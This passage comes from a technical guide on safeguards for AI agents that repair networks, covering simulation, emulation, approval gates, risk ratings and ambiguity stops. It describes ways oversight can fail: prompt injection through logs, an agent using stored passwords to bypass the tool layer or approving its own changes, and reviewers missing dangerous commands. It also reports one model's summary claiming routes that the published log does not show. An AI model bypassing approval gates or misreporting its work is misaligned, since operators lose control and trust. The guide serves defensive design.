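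The Miami change would almost certainly have passed validation. A rule that announces every internal route is legal, and the router could not detect that Cloudflare did not want it. Validation also covers only one device, so it cannot detect a setting that does not match the one on the router at the other end of a link.

### Simulating the forwarding

Batfish looks at the network as a whole. It works in roughly three steps:

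1. It reads the configuration of every router and translates them all into a common model.
2. It calculates which routes the routers would exchange and which forwarding table each would end up with.
3. It follows imaginary packets through those tables to answer questions such as "Can the branch office reach the payroll server?"

Simulating the network with its configurations from before and after a change shows how its behaviour would differ. This can reveal that a route has disappeared, that traffic now bypasses a firewall, or that a branch office can reach a server that should be closed to it. Simulating about 3,000 routers takes around ten processors, 64 gigabytes of memory and less than five minutes, so most companies could do it before every change. Collecting all of the configurations and keeping them current takes more work than running the simulation.

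Simulation could have exposed the Miami leak, but only if it compared the routes Miami would announce to its neighbours before and after the change. A check that Cloudflare's data centres could still reach one another would have passed, because the leak did not remove any of those paths. The simulation also needed some example routes from companies such as Meta, because without outside routes it would have had none to leak. Finally, Batfish's model had to define "internal" as broadly as the router does.

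Even a perfect simulation of forwarding would not have predicted the congestion between Miami and Atlanta, because congestion depends on how much traffic follows each path, and the configurations do not contain that information.

Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, tested whether access to a simulator makes agents safer. They returned to Cornetto and let the agents fetch files, make edits one at a time and undo them. In some runs, an agent could also call Batfish to see which statements it had fixed and which it had broken. The results for GPT-5 mini were:

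| Method | Fix score | Regression rate | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no tools | 33.9% | 13.3% | $0.018 |
| Up to 30 steps, no simulation | 45.2% | 4.4% | $0.091 |
| Up to 20 steps, with simulation | 42.7% | 0.9% | $0.050 |
| Up to 30 steps, with simulation | 40.8% | 1.3% | $0.049 |

Most of the improvement in safety came from letting the model work in steps. Simulation then reduced the remaining regressions by more than two thirds, though the model also fixed slightly less. Asadli and colleagues suggest that the model became more cautious about editing. The extra model use costs about five cents a case, which is almost nothing compared with the cost of an outage.

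The test makes simulation look more effective than it would be on most production networks. The agent could check its work against the same list of statements that the researchers used to score it, and few production networks have such a complete list. Even so, some regressions remained, which is odd because the simulator would have reported each one. This could happen if an agent submitted its repair without running a final check, or ran out of steps with a bad edit still in place. Operators should have ordinary code, rather than the model, run the simulation on the final version and reject it if anything unexpected has broken.

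### An emulated copy of the network

An emulated copy of the network runs the manufacturers' actual router software on ordinary computers, with the virtual routers connected like the real ones. The checklist for engineers recommends building the copy with ContainerLab or Cisco's CML. The agent can apply its change to the copy, wait for the routers to converge and test the result.

Because the copy runs real software, it reproduces the temporary effects of each command and oddities that a simulator's developers may not know about. *A Composable Emulation Framework for Whitebox Switches* (Miao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports that operators of one production network used the paper's emulator to troubleshoot 97.5% of 203 issues in a year. The operators were investigating issues, not testing proposed changes, but their use of the emulator shows that emulation is useful outside research.

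A copy of the Miami router would have interpreted "internal" as the real router did and reproduced the leak. To notice it, an engineer would also have needed virtual neighbours standing in for Meta and for Cloudflare's internet providers, and a test that checked what those providers received. The change would have looked harmless in a simulation that covered only Cloudflare's own network.

The main disadvantage of emulation is the hardware it requires. One system needed 2,000 to 4,000 processors and four to eight terabytes of memory to emulate about 4,000 devices, and took around half an hour. In *REAL*, Xia, Li and colleagues consider ordinary emulation impractical for large networks for this reason and propose a method that needs less hardware. A company with a dozen routers may need only one server, as long as it can get the software. In *What building a network emulation platform taught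 me about digital twins*, posted on a vendor's forum, an engineer warns that virtual routers vary considerably in availability, licensing and features. The engineer also found that some responded long before they were ready to exchange routes, so a test that starts too early can report faults that do not exist.

Like NIKA's networks, an emulated copy lacks specialised hardware and the full load of real traffic, so it helps to reproduce the original problem in the copy before trying the repair. If the branch cannot reach payroll in production but can in the copy, the copy does not contain the cause, and testing the repair there cannot show whether it works.

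### A trial on one device

The last test is to apply the change to one production device and watch what happens. This is a limited live test, because the device carries real traffic. It can reveal problems with hardware, load and users' own programs that no copy would have shown. However, a bad change causes a real fault, and the operator has to wait long enough for the trouble to appear. Ideally, the operator uses a timed commit, which undoes the change if nobody confirms it.

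Applying a change gradually can limit the damage. Cloudflare (2026) reports that a harmful change caused an outage on 20 February 2026 for some customers who use their own internet addresses on its network. The company was applying the change gradually and reversed it before it reached all of these customers.

The Miami change shows that changing a single device can still be risky. Cloudflare's automation ran on only one router, but that router's neighbours were other companies' networks, and the leaked routes spread through them. Fifteen minutes passed before the network team began to investigate, and another ten before an operator reversed the change. A better device for a trial has few users, a working second path and no BGP neighbours outside the company. There may be no such device for trying a change to the filters that face outside neighbours, so the earlier tests have to be stronger.

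### When the model of the network is wrong

A change can pass a dry run and still cause an outage, even when the software works as designed. One reason is that the simulated or emulated network differs from the real one.

Ye, Tafoya and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification*, interviewed network engineers to find out why so few use simulators like Batfish after almost two decades of research. They blame hand-written models, which omit features, contain mistakes and are hard to maintain. *Self-evolving network verifiers* (2026) notes that Batfish's maintainers have spent a decade adding support for manufacturers and protocols and tracking down undocumented behaviour. Each new release of router software can make the model outdated again. The paper proposes continually comparing the model with emulated routers and having a coding agent fix it wherever the two differ.

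Emulation avoids that problem but tests only one set of conditions at a time. If the agent shuts down interface 3 in a copy where the backup link is working, the branch stays connected and the test passes without showing that the branch now depends on a single link. Cornetto has the same limit, because Protogeros and colleagues tested each repair under only one set of conditions.

A simulator can repeat the test with each link down in turn. A network with 150 links needs 150 runs, which take two and a half hours at a minute each. Testing every pair of failures takes 11,175 runs, or nearly eight days. Some verification tools can prove that a property holds under all these failures without testing each one, but they too depend on an accurate model.

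### When the network changes after the test

The copy of the network may also be out of date. In *Aether* (2026), agents test proposed changes on a copy that is periodically updated with telemetry, and a person gives final approval. A test run between updates can miss a filter that an engineer has just added.

A test result can also go out of date while a change waits for approval. Suppose a test at 14:00 shows that the backup link can carry the branch's traffic. The backup fails at 14:25, someone approves the change at 14:40, and the agent shuts down the main link. The branch goes offline even though the test was correct when it ran and the approval was reasonable.

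The remedy is to record what the test relied on. Here that would include the configurations of the routers on both paths and the fact that the backup link was up. Just before applying the change, ordinary code should read those items again. If any have changed, it should cancel the change and repeat the test.

### When nobody wrote down what the network should do

A test can check only for behaviour that someone specified. Liu and colleagues tested for unwanted behaviour only when the task explicitly prohibited it, and they warn that a configuration could pass every test and still leak routes or break connections elsewhere. Similarly, if the only test for a payroll ticket is whether the branch can reach the payroll server, an agent could pass it by opening the firewall to everyone.

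Cornetto could derive its list of statements from a correct version of each network. An operator whose network has a fault has no such version. The operator could record how the network behaves now and treat that as correct, but the record would include the fault and perhaps old mistakes nobody has noticed.

An easier approach, which does not need a complete specification, is for the agent to list the differences it expects before the test. For the Miami router, the list would read "Neighbours stop receiving Bogotá's addresses. No neighbour receives a new route." Software then calculates all of the actual differences and blocks the change if it finds any that are not on the list. With outside routes in the simulation, the leak would have shown up as a long list of new announcements, which is also what an approver most needs to see. For a repair, the expected differences should include the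 end of the original symptom, so that a harmless but ineffective change also fails the test.

The agent may be wrong about what a change will do, and some changes have so many legitimate effects that listing them is hard. A person who knows the network should review the list of expected effects for any change that affects more than a few routes.

### Dry run on, execution off

An operator can also make testing the default. Smith and Pai's draft requires that dry-run mode be on and the execution of repairs be off by default. An operator has to change both settings before the agent can make live changes, so changing only one by mistake does not allow them.

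The rule prevents accidents when an operator installs the agent. Once somebody has changed both settings, the rule does not require a dry run before each repair. It also does not specify what a dry run must include, so a system that only printed its plan could comply. An operator who adopts the rule should add a minimum test for each type of action. A diff and the router's own validation may be enough for a new interface description, but a change to a BGP filter needs at least a simulation with outside routes.

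Smith and Pai's draft would not let an agent make the Miami change, because it says agents must never modify routing policies or route filters, even with an operator's permission. The leak is a good argument for that ban, because the change was intentional, valid and only nine lines long. But the ban would also stop an agent from repairing several of the faults in Cornetto, such as a missing entry in a list of permitted routes. The agent could still diagnose such a fault, but a person would have to make the edit.

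## Requiring approval for every action that is not read-only

A dry run shows what a change would do, but someone still has to decide whether to make it. The simplest safe policy is to let the agent read freely and hold every other action at an approval gate until it is permitted. This works only if the operator sorts the actions correctly, and some that look read-only can make changes.

### Actions that only look read-only

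A read-only action, such as listing a router's OSPF neighbours, obtains information without changing the configuration or operational state. Resetting a BGP session is not read-only because it changes the operational state, even though it doesn't edit the configuration.

A tool that accepts any command, like the one on Juniper's server, can't be classified as either read-only or write. Labeling it read-only because agents mostly use it for reading gives them write access without approval. Permitting only commands that begin with "show" is safer, but on many routers such a command can still write its output to a file on the device. A safer option is a separate tool for each kind of reading, with the command fixed in code and the model supplying only the device or interface.

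Some commands that only display information can still harm the device. Debug commands make a router report its internal events as they happen. Cisco warns in the manual for its 1710 router that debugging gets high priority on the processor and "can render your router unusable". An ordinary display command can also take up a lot of processor time. Cisco_lite (2009), a user of Cisco's support forum, reported that "show memory debug leaks" had taken all of a large switch's processor time. Another user replied that a debug command had once left a switch unusable until somebody restarted it. *Before You Let AI Touch Your Network, Do These 7 Things* quotes an engineer who calls it "100% safe" for an agent to run a command that lists interfaces. That is fair for that command, but not for every command that starts with "show".

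Clearing counters erases evidence, but its risk is easy to underestimate because it changes no settings and interrupts no traffic. Smith and Pai rate it low risk, as an action with no lasting effect, and rank it as the least disruptive step after raising an alert. If the agent clears the payroll link's counter of 48,211 damaged packets, nobody can later compare that total with an earlier one. If a link is still damaging 700 packets a minute, its counter will read 700 one minute after being cleared, which looks like a great improvement. The draft requires the software to record the old value first, but every other tool that reads the counter loses it. On some devices, the command resets only the figures shown at the command line, which then differ from those in the monitoring system. Extreme Networks, which makes switches, reserves the command for administrators. The agent rarely needs to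 clear counters, because two readings a minute apart show whether errors are still occurring.

An engineer's intent doesn't reliably show whether a command is read-only either. Facebook's outage of October 2021 began with a command meant to assess the capacity of its backbone network. A bug in an audit tool let the command through, and it disconnected the backbone. Communications of the ACM reports that the exact command and the bug remain uncertain, so outsiders can't tell how the command had that effect.

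An operator should therefore keep a list of known read-only commands, limit how often the agent may run the heavier ones, and require approval for anything not on the list. A new command then needs a person's approval by default. A list of known dangerous commands would instead let the agent run any dangerous command that nobody had thought to include.

### The prompt, the tools and the device account

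An operator can enforce this line in three places.

| Place | What stops a forbidden write | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The model does not request it | The model overlooks or misapplies the instruction |
| Tool layer | Code refuses to send it | The code has a bug, or a tool is too general |
| Device account | The router rejects it | The account has more rights than it needs |

An instruction such as "never change a device without asking" makes the agent less likely to make a forbidden request, but nothing in the prompt can block one. Other text in the prompt can also weaken the instruction's effect. Smith and Pai point out that logs and interface descriptions end up in the prompt, so an attacker who can write to either may be able to influence the model.

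They still want the software to tell the model its limits, so that the model makes fewer proposals the software has to reject and can explain why it is handing a case to a person. But they write that telling the model "does NOT replace programmatic enforcement".

The tool layer is ordinary code between the model and the device. It can block an action or hold it for approval, and engineers can test it. But it controls only the actions that pass through it. If the agent can also open a shell on a machine that stores router passwords, it can use them to log in to the routers directly, bypassing the tool layer.

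The device's own permissions close that gap. *RFC 8341* (Bierman and Bjorklund, 2018) defines a standard for access rules on devices managed through NETCONF or RESTCONF, with separate default settings for reading, writing and executing. According to *Access Control*, a guide to these rules from the software company YumaWorks, the write setting denies changes by default and protects the configuration whichever operation the program uses. The execute setting governs operations and actions, which would normally include a session reset, so an operator who checks only the write setting may leave the agent able to reset sessions. These rules do not cover command-line logins, which need their own restrictions.

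In a sound arrangement, the agent's tools log in with a read-only account. A separate program holds the account that can write, and uses it only for changes with a valid approval. Bilal and colleagues also separate proposing from executing, so an agent can draft a change but can't apply it. If someone manipulates the model, or a tool has a bug, the router still rejects any write from the agent's account.

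### A gate that waits for a typed "yes"

NetworkGeekStuff's *Using an AI Agent to Inspect, Configure, and Troubleshoot a Cisco Network* describes a small working approval gate for an OpenAI model connected to a virtual lab with two Cisco routers and two Linux machines. Two of the model's tools were read-only: one returned a map of the lab, and the other used fixed commands to fetch a device's configuration. A third tool could run any commands on a device.

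When the model called the third tool, ordinary Python code printed the device's name and the commands, then stopped until the author typed "yes" or "no". After a "no", the program sent the model a message that the author had rejected the commands, and the model had to propose something else. The model could not skip the approval step, because it could send commands of its own choosing to the device only through this code.

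In one test, the author added a bad route to the second router and told the agent only that the two Linux machines could not communicate. The agent read all four configurations, found the route and asked to delete it. The author agreed, and the connection came back.

The gate also had weaknesses that a production system should avoid. During an earlier job, each router's command list included "write memory", which saves the configuration so that it survives a restart. One "yes" therefore approved both trying the changes and making them permanent, before anyone had tested the result. The prompt showed the commands but no evidence, and the model's account was not a reliable substitute. The model wrote in its closing summary that the routing tables showed the new routes, but the tables in the published log list no routes. Part of the log was left out, however, and the model may have read the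 tables again.

The agent also kept trying to send ordinary traffic over the lab's management network before the author told it to ignore that network. NetworkGeekStuff calls the approval prompt "a bare minimum safeguard" and advises against running the tool unsupervised in production.

### The draft's catalogue and its risk levels

A person can't sensibly review an unlimited range of commands, so Smith and Pai start by limiting what the agent can propose. The developers write a fixed catalogue of everything the software can do, called the action registry. Each entry gives the action's parameters, its risk level and whether it can be reversed. The software discards any proposal that is not in the catalogue, and the model cannot add to it.

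The operator then chooses which actions in the catalogue to allow. An action can run only if it is on the operator's allow list and not on the block list. If one engineer allows interface changes in general and another blocks them, the agent cannot make them.

Every action is low, medium or high risk, and the operator sets the highest level that the agent may carry out on its own. The default is medium. For anything above it, the software opens a ticket and waits for a person. The draft's examples give this result:

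| Action | Risk level | Approval needed by default? | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear a counter | Low | No | Erases evidence |
| Ask a BGP neighbour to resend its routes | Low | No | Adds work for a busy processor |
| Reset a BGP session | Medium | No | Interrupts traffic that uses its routes |
| Turn an interface off or on | Medium | No | Can cut off everyone behind it |
| Change a link's routing cost | High | Yes | Moves traffic to other links |
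| Change a BGP neighbour's settings | High | Yes | Can stop the session from working |

Once the operator has enabled repairs, turned off dry-run mode and put the relevant actions on the allow list, the agent can shut down a branch office's main link without anyone's approval. By default, it can take up to five actions an hour, or 120 a day, each on a single target, which is a high limit for a system whose diagnoses may be wrong.

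The ratings also depend only on the type of action, not on where it happens. Raising the routing metric on the branch's main link moves traffic to the backup but keeps the main link available if the backup fails. Shutting down the main link removes that fallback, yet the draft rates this as less risky. Turning off an unused interface gets the same rating as turning off a hospital's only link. An operator can list the hospital's link as protected, but somebody has to remember to do it.

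Setting the ceiling to low would stop the resets and shutdowns, but the agent could still clear counters without approval. The draft covers only systems that can act without approval, and it has no level at which every write needs it. An operator who wants that policy has to add a level below low. It would also help if an action's rating could rise depending on its target, so that any change to a site's last working link counts as high.

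### What an approver needs to see

A reviewer who sees only a command in the approval prompt has to trust the diagnosis behind it. The draft does little to address this. For an action above the ceiling, it calls for a notice with the proposed action. Its general notice to operators must include the problem, earlier attempts, the model's analysis, the state of the device and the urgency, but need not include other possible causes, a dry-run result or a way to undo the change.

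Imagine a variant of the payroll ticket in which the link really is damaging packets. A complete request might look like this:

```
Change:        branch-1: disable interface 3 (exact command attached)
               does not save the configuration
Symptom:       payroll keeps timing out at the branch since 09:00
Evidence:      interface 3, damaged packets: 48,211 at 09:12,
               48,911 at 09:13; 6,300 arrived intact in that minute
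               100 pings to payroll: 11 lost
Rival causes:  firewall change: none since 2 December
               full link: no; 12% used, no packets dropped from queue
Not ruled out: fault in the headquarters router's interface
Dry run:       branch reaches the same networks over the backup link;
               no other path changes
Could affect:  40 people at the branch; backup carries 100 Mb/s,
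               branch peaked at 60 Mb/s last week
Way back:      enable interface 3; access to branch-1 over the
               backup link tested at 09:20
Valid until:   09:45, or any change to the backup link or to
               either router's configuration
```

The reviewer can check the main claim without trusting the agent's reasoning. The router received 7,000 packets in a minute and 700 of them were damaged. That 10% rate is consistent with the 11 lost pings. The remaining alternative cause does not change the decision, because moving traffic to the backup would help either way. "Could affect" lists the blast radius, which is the devices, services and users that a wrong change could harm. Ordinary code should fill in the readings, the exact command and the dry-run result directly from their sources, so the model cannot misreport them.

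Approval should cover one use of that command on that router. If the command fails, the agent needs a new approval before trying another interface. The program that holds the write account can enforce this by storing a fingerprint of the approved text. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the text, and it changes if anyone edits even one character. Before applying the change, the program recalculates the fingerprint, checks the time and confirms that the conditions on the last line still hold. If the backup link has failed in the meantime, the approval lapses.

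The program also has to check who approved each action. The checklist for engineers suggests using a ticket or a chat message as the gate. This is convenient, but an agent that can edit tickets or post in the same channel might approve its own actions. The approval should come from a named person's account that the agent cannot use.

### How often reviewers miss a bad change

If an operator reviews 50 proposals a day and 10% are wrong, there are five bad changes to catch. An operator who catches 80% of them, which may be optimistic, still approves one bad change a day, or 365 a year.

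Recent evidence comes from programming, where agents often ask permission before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports that users of the company's programming agent accept 97% of permission requests. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably harmless.

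In an experiment described in the same post, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which a model reviews each command, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

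Adding human review after that check would have helped very little. The testers rejected only six of the 116 commands that the check let through, so the two together would have caught 943, or 89.6%. If the testers had missed commands independently of the check, they should have caught about 16 of the 116.

These results come from a company that sells the automated check, and the testers were not risking their own code. A network engineer who would have to explain an outage might read more carefully. But an engineer with 50 proposals a day might not, since reading them at five minutes each would take more than four hours. If the engineer caught 13.6% of bad changes, as the testers did, more than four of the five in the example would get through.

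Even well-rested reviewers can be affected by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. The research described earlier found that people rely too much on answers from overconfident language models. In the example, 90% of the proposals are right, so a reviewer who approves everything will usually be correct and will get used to agreeing.

People seem to reject larger proposals more often. Users of the same agent rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval and 3% of individual permission requests. They may have rejected many plans because they wanted something different, not because the plans were dangerous. The difference is still a reason to ask for one decision about a complete repair instead of separate approval for each command.

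The reviewer should also see a shorter queue with fewer mistakes. If the dry run blocks three of the five bad proposals, a reviewer who still catches 80% of the remaining two lets one through every two and a half days. The real improvement may be smaller, because mistakes that pass the dry run are probably also harder for a person to spot.

An operator can use Anthropic's method to test its own reviewers. Someone occasionally submits a proposal with a known mistake, and the program that applies changes refuses it even if a reviewer approves it. If reviewers approve half of these proposals, the approval step is stopping far fewer bad changes than the operator assumed. Despite its results, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and those surely include changes to a router that carries thousands of users' traffic.

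### The Rogers outage of July 2022

Reviewers have limited time, so many operators closely review only the changes rated high-risk. This depends on accurate ratings, and Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecommunications companies, got one wrong.

Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent report for Canada's telecommunications regulator, reconstructs what happened. Rogers was upgrading its core network in seven phases. The network carried its mobile, home internet and business traffic. Rogers rated the first change high risk and later ones medium. The algorithm that calculated the ratings gave weight to earlier successes, so after the earlier phases went well, it reduced the risk rating of a change in the sixth phase to low.

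A low rating meant that staff did not have to examine the change further, get approval from more senior people or test it in a laboratory. The change, meant to clean up the configuration, deleted a filter from the distribution routers, which pass routes to the core. The filter had kept a very large number of outside routes from reaching the core routers, and Rogers had not limited how many routes those routers would accept.

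Staff deleted the filter at 4:43 a.m. on 8 July, and the core began failing within two minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, many of them could not call 911, and the outage lasted about 26 hours. Engineers reached their equipment through the same core network, so they lost remote access too. Rogers had made several changes that night, which made it hard to know which one to reverse. It took about 14 hours to find the cause.

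The earlier phases were poor evidence about the risk of this one because they had not removed the filter. Five successful steps can show that a team works carefully, but they are weak evidence of what a different command will do. Xona Partners write that industry practice treats such a filter change as high risk and requires a laboratory test. Rogers has since replaced its risk-rating algorithm, and the new one would have rated the change as high risk.

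No AI agent was involved, but an operator could easily make the same mistake with one, by giving a change a lower risk rating because the agent had handled the previous fifty tickets well. A good record may justify giving the agent more kinds of routine work, but the rating of a particular change should depend on what it touches and the worst it could do. Smith and Pai's levels are fixed, so at least a run of successes does not lower them.

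### Urgent repairs and advance approval

The main objection to approving every write is that an outage continues while a correct repair waits for approval. Phillips (2026), in *From automated response to reasoning*, cites an average downtime cost of $15,000 a minute. At that rate, ten minutes spent waking an engineer costs $150,000. The objection is sound even for outages that cost far less, such as a branch losing access to payroll.

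Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong change could do. If, as before, 10% of proposals are wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of those, review prevents a bad change in 8% of cases. If review adds ten minutes to an outage, it saves time overall only when a bad change would cause more than 125 minutes of extra outage on average (10 ÷ 0.08), assuming the delay and the extra outage affect the same number of people. Resetting one healthy BGP session by mistake usually causes a much shorter disruption than that, while deleting the filter at Rogers caused a 26-hour outage.

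An operator can review a narrow, reversible repair on a quiet day and approve it for future use. Each time the agent proposes that repair, ordinary code checks that the conditions of the approval hold. For the branch office, the approval might read: "Disable interface 3 on branch-1 if it has damaged more than 5% of packets for five minutes and the backup link is up with enough spare capacity. This approval can be used at most once a day and expires on 31 March." If any condition fails, a person reviews the proposal.

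This is close to an ordinary script, and a script may be enough when the conditions are this clear. The agent is still useful for investigating the ticket and identifying which approved repair applies. It should not be able to widen the approval, for example by applying it to interface 4.

People tend to widen such approvals themselves. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Anthropic's agent had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules permitted any Python program, which amounts to permitting anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off altogether. Engineers who are tired of approving session resets will be tempted to write a rule that allows any BGP command on any router. An expiry date forces somebody to review the rule, and the software can reject rules that do not name a single action and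 a specific set of devices.

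## Stopping the agent when the situation is unclear

Advance approval works only while the agent can confirm that the approval's conditions are met. Often it can't, because a log is missing or two causes fit the evidence equally well. An operator needs a hard stop for those situations, a condition under which code outside the model blocks every change and hands the case to a person.

### Six tests for ambiguity

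An instruction such as "stop if the situation is unclear" leaves the model to decide what counts as unclear. Code can enforce a stop only if the operator has defined ambiguity as something that code can check:

| Kind of ambiguity | What the code checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sources disagree | Independent readings differ by more than a set margin | One end of a link sent 9.0 Gb, the other received 6.2 Gb |
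| Telemetry is missing or stale | A required reading is absent or too old | The interface log has a gap when the session dropped |
| Two causes remain | More than one listed cause has passed every test | A flapping link and an overload both still fit |
| The target is unclear | The name in the ticket matches no device, or several | "The Leeds router" could be leeds-1 or leeds-2 |
| The model's answer is unreadable | The answer fails a format check | The proposal does not name an interface |
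| Repeated runs differ | Separate runs on the same evidence name different causes | Two runs blame the link and one blames a filter |

Operators have to base the margins on their own networks. Readings from the two ends of a healthy link normally differ a little, so a margin that is too tight would stop the agent unnecessarily.

An agent that has narrowed a fault to two possible causes can still make a repair that helps under both. For example, if either the cable or the headquarters router's interface is damaging packets, the agent can move the branch's traffic to a working backup link without knowing which is at fault. The code can require the agent to list the proposed action's effect under each remaining cause, and block the action if any entry is "no help" or "harm". A person should check these lists from time to time, because the model writes them and may be wrong.

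Smith and Pai treat an unreadable answer from the model, such as one with missing fields or inconsistent data, as a recommendation to call a person. They reason that the model has either malfunctioned or met a case too complex to put into the required format. One retry seems reasonable when only a bracket is missing, since asking again changes nothing on the router. The software should never fill in a missing interface number. An agent that runs out of turns should also hand over to a person rather than submit its best guess.

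Repeated runs are the easiest of these tests to misread. Suppose an agent names the right cause 70% of the time and each of three wrong causes 10% of the time, and its runs are independent. Three runs all name the right cause 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and all name the same wrong cause 0.3% of the time (3 × 0.1³). When all three agree, they are right 99% of the time, but they disagree in about two thirds of cases, which the agent hands over.

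In practice, the runs share a model and the same evidence, so they are not independent. If a two-year-old error count misleads the agent in one run, it will probably do so in all three, and each will produce the same diagnosis of a faulty cable. Agreement between runs is therefore only a weak reason to act, though disagreement is still a good reason to stop.

*Architecture and Requirements for Autonomous Agent Observability, Control and Intervention* (Wu, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar stop. The software would suspend a task and call an operator when the agent meets an ambiguous scenario, a conflict between policies, or a decision whose confidence score is below a threshold. The paper leaves it to the operator to define "ambiguous" and choose the threshold.

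### How sure is sure enough

Some doubt remains in almost every diagnosis, so a rule that the agent must be certain before it acts would forbid almost all repairs. The operator has to choose how much doubt to accept, depending on how much damage a mistake would do.

Let p be the probability that a repair is right. A right repair saves B minutes of outage compared with waiting for an engineer, and a wrong one adds H minutes. On average, acting gains

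p × B − (1 − p) × H

minutes. This is above zero only when

p > H ÷ (B + H)

If B is 20 and H is 180, the threshold is 180 ÷ 200, or 90%. An agent that acts at 80% loses an average of 20 minutes per attempt (0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 180 = −20). If B stays at 20, the threshold still varies widely between repairs. The values of H below are illustrative, except the last, which is the length of the Rogers outage.

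| Repair | B | H | Act only above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset one BGP session | 20 min | 5 min | 20% |
| Shut down a branch's main link | 20 min | 180 min | 90% |
| Delete a filter in a core network | 20 min | 1,560 min | 98.7% |

A threshold of 20% would let the agent reset a session even when its diagnosis is probably wrong. That is sensible only if H includes all the harm a wrong reset can do, such as delaying the correct diagnosis or destroying evidence.

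The calculation so far assumes both outcomes affect the same people. If they don't, B and H should be in user-minutes. Suppose a correct repair restores 40 people 20 minutes sooner, which saves 800 user-minutes, and a wrong one cuts off 400 people for 180 minutes, which adds 72,000 user-minutes of outage. The threshold rises from 90% to 98.9%.

Below the threshold, the agent's next step should usually be another read-only test. In odds, the threshold is H to B, or 9 to 1 in the 90% example. In the case of the dropped BGP session, the odds favoured a flapping link over an overload by only 3 to 1 after the agent found the processor busy, which was too low to act on. Reading the log took a few seconds and raised the odds to 60 to 1, which is enough to justify acting if the agent has ruled out other causes.

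### Why the agent's own confidence won't do

The calibration research covered earlier is one reason not to use a model's stated confidence as p, and the errors can be large enough to reverse the decision. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents that succeeded at 22% of their tasks had predicted 77%. Suppose such an agent is considering a repair with a B of 20 and an H of 40, so the threshold is 67%. Acting appears to gain 6 minutes on average if p is 77%, but it loses 27 minutes at the actual success rate of 22%.

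Changing how an agent is asked to estimate the chance of success helps somewhat. Kaddour's team got the best calibration by telling the agent to look for bugs in the work instead of simply assessing it. Estimates made before the task also tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, though the difference was not always significant.

A model may also act when its own stated confidence is too low to justify it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this with exam questions. A right answer earned one point, declining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost up to 100 points. The prompt included the size of the penalty. The researchers derive the same threshold in another form, in which a model facing a penalty of λ should answer only if its confidence is at least λ ÷ (1 + λ). A penalty of 9 gives a threshold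 of 90%, as in the 20-and-180 example.

The models almost never declined to answer, even at extreme penalties for wrong answers. Telling them to base the decision on their confidence made almost no difference. The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On the hardest questions, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5 mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. All ten models in the comparison improved, which is a good reason to put the threshold in code.

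But all ten models still scored below zero, which is what a model would have scored by declining every question. The code's rule was sound, but it relied on the models' stated confidence, which was inflated. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, stated an average confidence of 89% on these questions, and this differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points.

These results come from exam questions and 2025 models, and the evidence on whether models use their confidence is mixed. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that a model's internal confidence does influence whether it answers or abstains. Both findings could be true, because Wang and colleagues studied the confidence that models state, and they accept that internal confidence may match a model's decisions better. An operator who rents a model usually has access only to its stated confidence.

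A better source for p is how often engineers on the operator's own network have confirmed the agent's diagnosis of this kind of fault when the evidence was complete. Even if the agent was right in 45 of 50 cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%. To show with 95% confidence that its accuracy exceeds 90%, the agent needs 29 correct diagnoses in a row, because an agent with 90% accuracy would have less than a 5% chance of achieving that (0.9^29 = 4.7%). For the 98.7% threshold, it needs about 236 in a row. Few networks will ever have 236 comparable faults, so for the most dangerous repairs a flat ban is more practical than a threshold.

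### The stops in Smith and Pai's draft

Smith and Pai rely on fixed conditions instead of a calculated threshold. Their main stops are:

| Condition | What the agent may still do |
|---|---|
| It is uncertain whether an action will help or harm | Call a person |
| Two or more critical anomalies suggest convergence | Monitor, record and alert |
| The model is unreachable | Monitor, detect and alert |
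| Notifications are failing | Monitor, detect and log |
| Storage for the audit trail is failing | Keep a local log |
| Telemetry collection has failed | Shut down safely |
| The target is a protected management interface | Nothing on that interface |
| It has made five repairs in an hour | Call a person if problems remain |
| It has tried three times to fix one problem | Call a person |
| The repair has steps that depend on earlier steps | Leave the repair to a person |

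An operator can raise the hourly limit to 20 and the retry limit to five. The agent can also take at most three actions a day on any one target, or one if the action is irreversible. The software counts actions from the stored log, so restarting the agent does not reset the count. If the log is unreadable, the software treats the limit as reached.

The rule on uncertainty is weaker than it looks because Smith and Pai don't give a way to measure uncertainty and don't list it among the conditions that must trigger a call to a person. The nearest condition on their list is that the model itself recommends human intervention. A model that has misread an old error count is not uncertain, so it won't recommend that. The tests for ambiguity would fill this gap because code can run them whether or not the model is uncertain.

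The hourly limit applies to each agent separately, and in the draft each agent normally manages only the device it runs on. An operator with agents on 200 routers could therefore see 1,000 changes in an hour if one outage triggers all the agents or a model update gives them all the same fault. Wu and colleagues ask for a limit across the whole network as well as for each device, which would cap the total.

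The retry limit conflicts with another rule in the draft, which requires the software to undo a change and call a person if the problem has not improved. That rule seems to leave no room for a second attempt. Stopping after one failure is the safer reading, because a failed repair is evidence against the diagnosis.

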